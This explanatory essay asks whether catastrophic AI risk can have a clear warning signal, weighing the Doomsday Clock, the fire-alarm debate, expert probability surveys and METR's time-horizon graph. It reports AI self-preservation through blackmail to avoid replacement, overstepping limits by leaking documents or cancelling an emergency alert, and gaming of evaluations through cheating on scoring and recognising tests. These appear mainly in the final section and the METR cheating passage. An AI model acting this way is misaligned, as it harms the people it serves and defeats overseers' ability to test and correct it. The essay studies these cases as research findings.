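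The statement does not explain how the board converts these reasons into seconds. According to the Greek news report *Ο κόσμος βρίσκεται πιο κοντά από ποτέ στην «Ημέρα της Κρίσεως»* (Reporter.gr, 2026), a researcher at Oxford University argued in 2015 that the Clock reflects its keepers' strong sense of urgency more than a measurement of actual risk. The organisation's president, Alexandra Bell, replies that the Clock is not supposed to predict the future. In *Doomsday Clock 2026* (Rogers, 2026), she calls it "a tool for communicating how close we are to destroying the world".

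The Doomsday Clock clearly attracts attention, since a change of four seconds made international news. Its settings are harder to compare over time because the Clock originally covered nuclear weapons and now also includes climate change, biology and AI. The settings of 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and 85 seconds in 2026 therefore reflect different sets of risks. A single setting also doesn't show how much each risk contributed, so nobody can tell how much of the latest change is due to AI, or whether progress on AI safety would move the hand back if nuclear relations worsened.

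Another problem with the scale is that it ends at midnight, so the board has less room for further warnings as the hand gets closer. Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) notes that the Clock has recently switched from counting minutes to counting seconds. It went from 90 seconds in 2024 to 89 in 2025 and then to 85, and it is hard to believe that experts can distinguish dangers to the nearest second.

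There is little sign that governments respond to the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin* itself says that after its 2025 warning, the major powers became more aggressive and nationalistic instead of heeding it. The Clock may still keep nuclear war in the public mind or help campaigners, but the *Bulletin* does not claim that it changed policy that year.

### Why attention does not guarantee action

The Keeling curve is far more precise than the daily Covid case count, and more reliable in almost every respect, but the case count was part of a much larger and faster change in behaviour. This is probably mainly because people could do more about it. Someone who stayed at home in April 2020 immediately reduced their own risk of infection, and could see the local figures improve within weeks. Giving up flying makes no measurable difference to the Keeling curve or to a person's own chance of living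 through a heatwave. In the first warming stripes study, participants gave an average of 7.4 out of 10 when asked whether they agreed that their individual actions were too small to affect global temperatures.

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions, like protecting the ozone layer, depends on collective action, but from far more participants. A precise, trusted and famous record of atmospheric carbon dioxide has not prevented decades of weak action, because participants who see the measurements still have reasons to leave the work to others.

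A fast, personal count can change behaviour within days, but its influence depends on continuing fear, and people get used to the number or find that it no longer means what it did. That may be enough for an emergency that lasts months, but a danger that takes decades to control needs a way to turn measurements into decisions after the public has lost interest. The Montreal Protocol had one in its regular expert reviews.

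## Why does catastrophic AI risk have no comparable measurement?

Charles Keeling knew he wanted to measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but nobody has found a comparable quantity that rises and falls dependably with catastrophic AI risk. The field is young and may develop better instruments, but several of the obstacles come from the nature of the danger, and better tests would only partly remove them.

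### Several dangers without a common unit

Chlorine attacks ozone no matter who released it or why, so its concentration was a measure of much of the threat. Catastrophic AI risk has no such common ingredient. A terrorist group might use an AI model to help design a pathogen. AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps without approval for each one, might escape their developers' control. A test of a model's knowledge of virology helps assess the first risk but gives almost no information about the second. Results from tests of the two risks have no common unit, so nobody can add them together.

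AI's dangers and benefits also come from the same capabilities. In *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom* (Ioannou, 2026), the business scholar Ioannis Ioannou contrasts carbon emissions, a pure negative that governments simply need to reduce, with technology, which often does good and harm at once. He is writing about lost jobs and skills, not catastrophe, but the contrast applies here too. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. A rising score on a test of that ability is therefore partly good news, unlike a rise in chlorine over Antarctica.

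Ioannou adds that harm from AI is hard to attribute because the developer, the firm using the system and the firm's customers all contribute to it. Chemists, by contrast, could trace Antarctic chlorine to a few products from a few companies.

### Ability is only part of the danger

Most tests of AI measure what a system can do. Time horizons, for example, track the length of the tasks a model can complete. But the danger also depends on a system's aims, its safeguards and its users. Suppose a company offers a model that refuses to help with weapons, and thieves copy it and strip out the refusals. The two versions would score about the same on a test of knowledge, but the stolen one would be much more dangerous.

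An AI system's aims are harder to test than its abilities. A single success proves that a system can do something, but showing that it will not misuse an ability means predicting its behaviour in untested situations, including some that could arise only after people had given it more power. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models can tell when they are being tested, but not whether they tend to act on that knowledge. The researchers described measuring such tendencies as "nascent" and measuring abilities as more established.

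### Systems that recognise a test

The models' ability to tell tests from real use, which the team did measure, is a problem for every other test. The team gave 12 AI models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models to sort them. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

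The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that reason in writing sometimes wrote that they were in a test, with little effect on what they did next.

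Evaluators also cannot assume that models behave worse in real use than in tests and adjust for the difference. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it recognises that nothing real is at stake. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions, because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Atmospheric scientists had to worry about faulty instruments, but not about ozone reacting to being measured.

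### No past frequency, and perhaps no second chance

Doctors could forecast how many skin cancers extra ultraviolet light would cause because millions of people had already had skin cancer. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no rate to base a forecast on. They can count smaller AI failures, but nobody knows how their number relates to the chance of a very large one.

The harm may also come after people have lost the chance to prevent it. Chlorine over Antarctica also passed its threshold before anyone noticed, but the ozone layer could recover once emissions fell. An AI system that copied itself onto computers around the world and resisted removal would be strong evidence of danger, but by then people might be unable to shut it down. A smaller event could come earlier, though it would serve as a warning only if people concluded that it pointed to something worse.

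### The fire alarm argument

The best-known argument that AI will never produce an unmistakable signal comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will be extremely dangerous unless researchers first learn how to align it, which means making it pursue the goals people intend. He argues against people who think this work can wait until AGI is clearly close.

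In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported it. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke, someone would have done so in about 98 percent of groups. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 percent reported it.

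Yudkowsky argues that people are slow to react to signs of danger because they don't want to look panicky. Each person tries to seem calm while checking the others, who seem calm for the same reason. People leave when they hear a fire alarm but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is stronger evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. He thinks the alarm works because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish walking out.

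Yudkowsky argues that AI will produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign. Even the inventors of a technology often fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also thinks that AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how difficult their own work feels. Their work always feels difficult, because companies pay experts to do whatever is still difficult.

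He once asked a panel of well-known researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

Even clear achievements in AI are ambiguous evidence of how close AGI is. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a computer could play superb chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo's later success at the board game Go as a sign of more general progress, but he accepted that others could argue Go had been easier than expected. If researchers could observe a thousand Earths, they could measure how long AGI usually takes to follow a computer's victory at Go. They have only one, so nothing short of a working AGI would settle the argument.

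He concludes that anyone who plans to act on some future sign should act already, because people who have found reasons to dismiss today's evidence will probably find reasons to dismiss slightly stronger evidence. He also suggests that readers who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else shares their estimate and considers action proper. If they would then feel ready to act, fear of other people's judgement was holding them back.

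Much of this has held up. Yudkowsky expected sceptics to keep pointing out, until very late, that no machine could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots have since removed that objection, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. But worrying about AI in public has become more respectable than his essay suggests it would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They signed it even though no single event had settled the matter for everyone.

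### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, argued two years earlier that concern usually spreads in this gradual way. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment probably makes people less cautious in groups. She disputes both that fire alarms solve this problem and that people need an equivalent before they will act on other dangers.

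She starts with literal alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also sounded, but the participant surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when someone in a vest told them to leave. She thinks alarms still help in several ways. They wake people up, make an unbearable noise, and carry the authority of whoever runs the building. They also give nervous people a reason to leave besides their own fear. Most of these effects come in degrees, so a society can have some of them without one decisive moment.

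Grace then looks for a decisive moment in the history of other dangers and finds none for climate change, Covid or research on recombinant DNA. Her closest candidate for ozone, after what she describes as a quick look at Wikipedia, is a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that supported the theory of ozone depletion, nine years before the ozone hole became news. More often, she says, someone voices a mild worry, others respond, and the group gradually becomes more or less concerned, with the first person to act making it easier for the next.

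Grace's last argument is that people build fire alarms rather than discover them. Institutions chose a threshold in advance, when nobody was frightened, and decided what people should do when it was crossed. She suggests doing the same for AI by finding benchmarks that leave little room for personal judgement and getting agreement beforehand on what they mean and which precautions should follow.

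Grace's evidence about literal alarms is the weakest part of her reply. The filmed rerun shows one person among actors told to stay calm, which is a poor guide to a group in which everyone is unsure. She also quotes people on Twitter who ignored alarms, but a reader pointed out that some of those alarms may have been drills. In any case, Yudkowsky's claim about AI doesn't depend on how real alarms work, since AI could still lack a sign that everyone accepts.

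Grace's historical argument is stronger, and the ozone story supports it better than her brief account of that story does, since governments were already regulating CFCs before the hole appeared. But one commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* objected that the absence of alarms for most dangers may be one reason societies handle them badly, citing Covid, Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster. Grace explains how concern can grow without an alarm, but she doesn't show or claim that it grows fast enough. In a footnote, she says she suspects that for AI in particular, the moment when everyone is ready to act will come too late.

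The idea that people can build an alarm holds up best because it doesn't depend on a clear sign appearing naturally, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. Grace says the measure behind an alarm "needn't be accurate at all" as long as people agree to obey it. That may work for evacuating a dormitory, where a false alarm means ten minutes in the cold. Pausing a multibillion-dollar industry would be far more expensive, and companies and governments would have good reason to ask what the measure meant.

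### If the danger is missing

Yudkowsky and Grace both assume there is something to be alarmed about. Others think AI risk has no clear signal because the danger is remote, exaggerated or imaginary. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself, and so no reason to resist people. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared AGI to an alien invasion. The space industry has no alarm for that either, because nobody can be sure aliens exist until somebody spots a spaceship.

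Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, took a more moderate position, which the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* describes and criticises. He accepts that warning signs would matter and calls them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. He thinks these signs will appear well before human-level AI, leaving ample time to respond. He compares worrying before then to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss is supposed to justify almost any precaution, and he fears that this worry distracts from problems such as AI's effect on employment.

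The sceptics are right that the lack of a signal is evidence against the danger, but its strength depends on how likely a real danger is to have shown itself by now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, and a 50 percent chance that a real danger would have produced an undeniable sign by now. Having seen no sign, they should lower their estimate that the danger is real to about 11 percent. If they put the chance of a sign at 5 percent, their estimate should fall only to about 19 percent. Etzioni's reassurance therefore depends on his claim that the signs will come early, and the forum's main objection is that there may be little time between the canaries collapsing and human-level AI.

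Sceptics can also fairly object that waiting cannot refute a theory that predicts no clear sign of danger until it is too late. Yudkowsky could make much the same argument in a world where AI was harmless. His argument shows that the lack of a warning is weak reassurance, but it does not show that AI is dangerous, so the case for danger has to rest on other evidence.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

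With nothing to count, people have tried to put a number on expert opinion, known in AI circles as "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Individual answers cover almost the whole possible range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at under 0.01 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent.

Surveys give steadier figures. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority who gave very high numbers raised the mean. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that other respondents got differently worded questions, to test whether phrasing affected the answers. The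 median was either 5 or 10 percent each time, which is fairly stable, although the wording could still double the median.

People who give similar numbers often mean different things by them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, which could include disasters that most people survive. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. That survey defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, so a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would not count. Published figures for the same person can also differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the Nobel laureate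 Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50 percent.

Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave an average of 50.5 percent before it began, about three times the researchers' mean. The organisers point out that the audience had chosen to attend, though they had also changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average for 241 AI models that answered the researchers' question. This average probably adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from text that included people's published estimates.

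Other people can find errors in a measurement, as Scripps and NOAA can by comparing their readings at Mauna Loa. Forecasters can check a 70 percent chance of rain against hundreds of similar days. Nobody can check a 5 percent chance of human extinction this way, because no one would be left to do so if it happened. Estimates of extinction risk also include guesses about how people will respond, so an expert's estimate could fall because warnings had led governments and companies to act.

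Grace says an earlier survey's 5 percent median can partly serve as a fire alarm, because a worried person can cite it without relying on their own judgement. But it would be a poor guide to whether the danger was growing. If the median rose to 8 percent next year, AI might have become more dangerous, researchers might have read more alarming news, or the organisers might have reached a more worried group of researchers.

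## Can graphs of AI capability serve as the signal?

Tests of what AI systems can do give firmer numbers than surveys of expert opinion. The tests don't measure a system's aims or account for who uses it, but researchers can repeat them on each new model and plot the results over time. The best-known plot comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, and shows the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recounts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared this plot to the Keeling curve and suggested that it could guide global strategy on AI risk in the same way. Among graphs of AI capability, it probably has the best chance of becoming a salient signal.

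### How METR makes a point on the graph

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that METR expects a model to have a 50% chance of completing.

METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Each has written instructions and an automatic check of the result.

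METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, a kind of average that gives less weight to a single very slow attempt. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, an AI agent built on the model attempts each task, normally six times. METR records each run as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI takes. Its staff review suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

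The last step turns these results into one number. METR assumes that the model's chance of success, p, falls smoothly as the human time for the task, t, gets longer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

This is a logistic curve. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how much harder a task becomes each time its length doubles. A computer finds the values of α and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. Suppose α is 4, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes. The right-hand side is zero when log₂ t is 8, so the model has a 50 percent chance on tasks of 256 minutes, a little over four hours. For an 80 percent chance, the task can take only about 37 minutes. Real models show a similar gap. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours for 50 percent and 49 minutes for 80 percent.

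METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced member of the team might need much less.

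### Three rates of growth

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".

METR describes this growth by its doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and thought that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's later data support faster rates, but the rate depends on the starting date of the trend line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 131 days for models released since 2023, and METR's figure for models since 2024 was 89 days. The writer Dror Poleg's tracker shows about 188 days for the whole series. By late 2026 many people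 were quoting about four months.

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in forecasts. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from there, the horizon after one year would be about 17.5 hours if it doubled every seven months, 43 hours if it doubled every four months, and 92 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

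| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in one year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 fit to models since 2024 | 17-fold | About 92 hours |
| About 4 months | Later readings in 2026 | 8-fold | About 43 hours |
| About 7 months | Kwa and colleagues' fit to models since 2019 | 3.3-fold | About 17.5 hours |

The Mythos result favours the faster rates because by spring it had nearly reached the slowest forecast for November. But METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. All three forecasts are above that level, so in November the tasks used to make them could not show which was right.

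### Where the measurement breaks down

METR struggles to measure long time horizons because it has too few long tasks. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and long tasks are expensive because someone has to pay experts to spend days on each. Once a model can do nearly everything in the set, the estimate of the task length at which it would fail half the time depends on a few tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. A LessWrong post by shash42, *How to game the METR plot* (2025), adds that solving a single extra task almost guarantees that a new model will continue the trend.

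Decisions about the analysis also change the estimates, even when the models stay the same. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimates for some recent models by up to 20 percent. The January switch to a larger set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent.

Cheating has caused the widest range of estimates so far. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. More runs would not settle the question, because the two ends of the range reflect different decisions about what counts as success. The problem may get worse, since more capable models will probably be better at finding flaws in scoring programs.

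The trend has held up better than the individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including those of people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

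Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness in METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the data this is roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps are tenfold and look the same on the graph. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted a general score of AI ability in place of human time, the result almost matched METR's line. The graph may therefore track overall ability well even where its unit, human working time, is less exact than it looks.

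Some critics dispute the exponential trend. METR's straight-line fit on a logarithmic scale explained 98 percent of the variation among 15 leading models, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues for a competing account of the same data. METR rejects one alternative, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, because nobody has seen the growth slow. It adds that when such a curve is fitted only to its rising part, tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The graph therefore cannot reliably predict a ceiling or rule one out.

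### Clean tasks and messy work

METR can score hundreds of runs because a program can check the answers to its tasks, but most work can't be checked this way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that made the graph famous, METR said that models could not yet reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant.

METR tried to close this gap in an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one new task,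 models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some abilities, mostly those whose results can be checked, continued to grow exponentially.

Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which is messier still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the success rate keeps rising at the same pace as tasks get shorter, the agents in October would have succeeded half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR had estimated for Mythos months earlier.

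The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader case from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's graph were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Because OpenAI staff had given the AI some ambiguous or impossible tasks, Naam raised the company's own figure, which narrowed the gap.

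Part of the gap comes from definitions. OpenAI's estimates are for work inside the company, while METR times newcomers, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this would still leave a threefold or fourfold difference. The real-world figures are also rising. OpenAI's success rate on the shorter group of tasks doubled in seven months. The evidence suggests that METR's graph is right about the direction of change but a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job an AI can do today.

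### Benchmarks that fill up

Most other AI tests, known as benchmarks, have a fixed set of questions and a score out of 100, so they become useless as models approach the top score. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast future AI systems' benchmark scores, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge those systems do not exist yet. METR's human-time scale has no maximum, so in principle it can compare a model that struggles with a two-minute job to one that completes a day's work.

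*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* describes a test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, on 37 sets of questions that it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, while the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four. With so many nearly perfect scores, the researchers could no longer fit a sensible curve, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate of Astra's time horizon.

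A benchmark is a poor warning signal once models score near its maximum, because its graph flattens while the models continue to improve. A reader who did not know why might conclude that progress had stopped. METR's graph avoids this problem only while METR can supply longer tasks, and after it added Mythos in May 2026, the original tasks could measure little further improvement. Lee (2026) had written a month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

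In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that longer tasks can solve the problem. He argues that a benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. For an ability such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding would transform the world, and later gains would be refinements. The same rise in score could therefore mean a huge change or almost none. METR tried to provide a meaningful scale by using human working time, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that it works only in part.

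### Reading a curve that doubles

Even if METR's measurements were perfect, many people would still misjudge a quantity that doubles every few months. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series, shown as numbers or graphs. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience of things that grow.

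Later work during the Covid pandemic was more encouraging. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans tended to picture cases as rising by a steady amount each day. When prompted to avoid this mistake, people made better estimates and became more supportive of social distancing.

METR's graph looks very different on an ordinary scale than on a logarithmic one. On an ordinary scale that ends at 16 hours, GPT-4's 4 minutes reaches less than half of one percent of the graph's height and GPT-5 reaches about a fifth, so years of progress look almost flat before a sudden steep rise. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, and the series becomes a nearly straight line. Experts like this because a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend.

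Other readers may find logarithmic graphs harder to understand. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same record of deaths on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. About 84 percent of the ordinary-scale group answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 41 percent of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and reported different levels of worry. However, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that the scale made no difference to Canadians' support for confinement measures, so a misleading impression does not always change what people want governments to do.

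The participants in those studies already knew why a rising number of deaths was bad. Readers of METR's graph also have to be persuaded that longer software tasks matter, and no choice of scale can do that. People who heard the phrase "ozone hole" understood at once that something had broken, but a straight line rising gently looks like normal business growth.

### Who uses the graph

Despite these obstacles, the graph is known well beyond researchers. A February 2026 Coast FM news report, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, opens with the remark that on some days the whole tech world seems to be waiting for the graph's next update. Rogé Karma cited the graph in The Atlantic as evidence that the AI boom is not a bubble. The policy explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a major review of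 the evidence on AI's abilities and risks.

Campaigners have used the graph as a warning. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it helped start the push for a slowdown in AI development before the subject reached American front pages in the summer of 2026, and the advocates included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited it in a call for stronger safeguards. The graph has had more political influence than most AI measurements, though these people probably all had other reasons for concern, and nobody can separate its effect from the effect of those reasons.

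People who build and fund AI like the graph too, and *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) collects examples. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that the performance of long-running AI agents was the exponential curve to bet on. Extending METR's trend, they projected that agents could do a century of expert work by 2037. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote, perhaps half-jokingly, that the world's stock markets depended on the METR graph.

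The essay's author wrote a task for METR's set and now regrets it. The essay argues that METR's graph is more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public, and that it may speed up the progress it records. The author compares it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, said in 2000 that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy because firms expected to fall behind if they did not keep pace. METR's trend line could become a similar target for AI companies, even if none of them trains its models on METR's tasks.

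This objection is plausible but unproven. The Sequoia article shows that investors cite the graph, but not that they would have spent less without it, and AI companies have their own measurements. The author admits that the list of examples is incomplete and that governments seem to learn from such evidence. The examples do show that people can draw opposite conclusions from the graph. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whose article the essay quotes, found that optimists read it as proof that powerful AI was close, while worried readers saw an approaching apocalypse. Few people saw the ozone hole as an investment opportunity, although DuPont did find one in CFC substitutes.

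### The graph on the six tests

The graph does best on measurement. METR publishes its data, which let outsiders find the faults described above. The newest evidence is harder to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November 2026 METR reported that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence, which it considered commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's access also depends on the company's permission. If the most advanced AI work takes place inside companies, the public may have to trust numbers that nobody outside can reproduce, unlike the readings behind the Keeling curve.

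The METR graph mainly reaches people who already follow AI, and it gives them little reason to fear for themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique in Transformer, Nathan Witkin observes that many people who share the graph imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, which is the most personal message most readers could take from it.

Readers can easily attribute each point to a company, but the cause of the rise is less clear. Naam contrasts two explanations for Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR judged that research done with AI's help probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of it. The difference matters for policy because limiting companies' spending and computing power would do less to slow AI that was increasingly improving itself.

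The graph could also give an early warning, since it was climbing for years before any AI catastrophe. But unlike Farman's ozone graph, METR's has no normal range to compare new values with, and no level that experts agree is dangerous. A reader can see that the horizon has gone from four hours to twelve, but not whether twelve is dangerous. Governments could choose a threshold in advance, as Grace proposed for AI benchmarks generally, but with an interval as wide as 5.3 to 60.6 hours, they might argue for months about whether a model had crossed it.

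The graph is weakest as a guide to catastrophic danger. Long software tasks are relevant to whether an AI agent could work unsupervised or break into computers, but much less relevant to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The graph also leaves out how a model behaves. A model that cheats more often can even appear less capable, because its horizon gets shorter when METR re-scores a cheated run as a failure.

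## Can demonstrations of AI misbehaviour serve as the signal?

A demonstration can show most readers what an AI system might do to them, which a graph of task lengths cannot. A demonstration here means a staged test that researchers publish to show how a system would behave in a particular situation. Nobody gets hurt, unlike in a real incident, and the result is an action that anyone can describe to a friend.

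### Blackmail in a fictional company

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. In one test, the model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Agentic Misalignment* that this was one of the card's most entertaining details and had "attracted a lot of media attention".

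Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers and published the results that June, also under the title *Agentic Misalignment*. The term refers to an AI agent pursuing its own ends against the wishes of the people it works for. Each model acted for a fictional company and could see sensitive information. The researchers either threatened to replace the model or gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Models from every major developer blackmailed executives in some runs, and some leaked confidential documents to competitors. In a more extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

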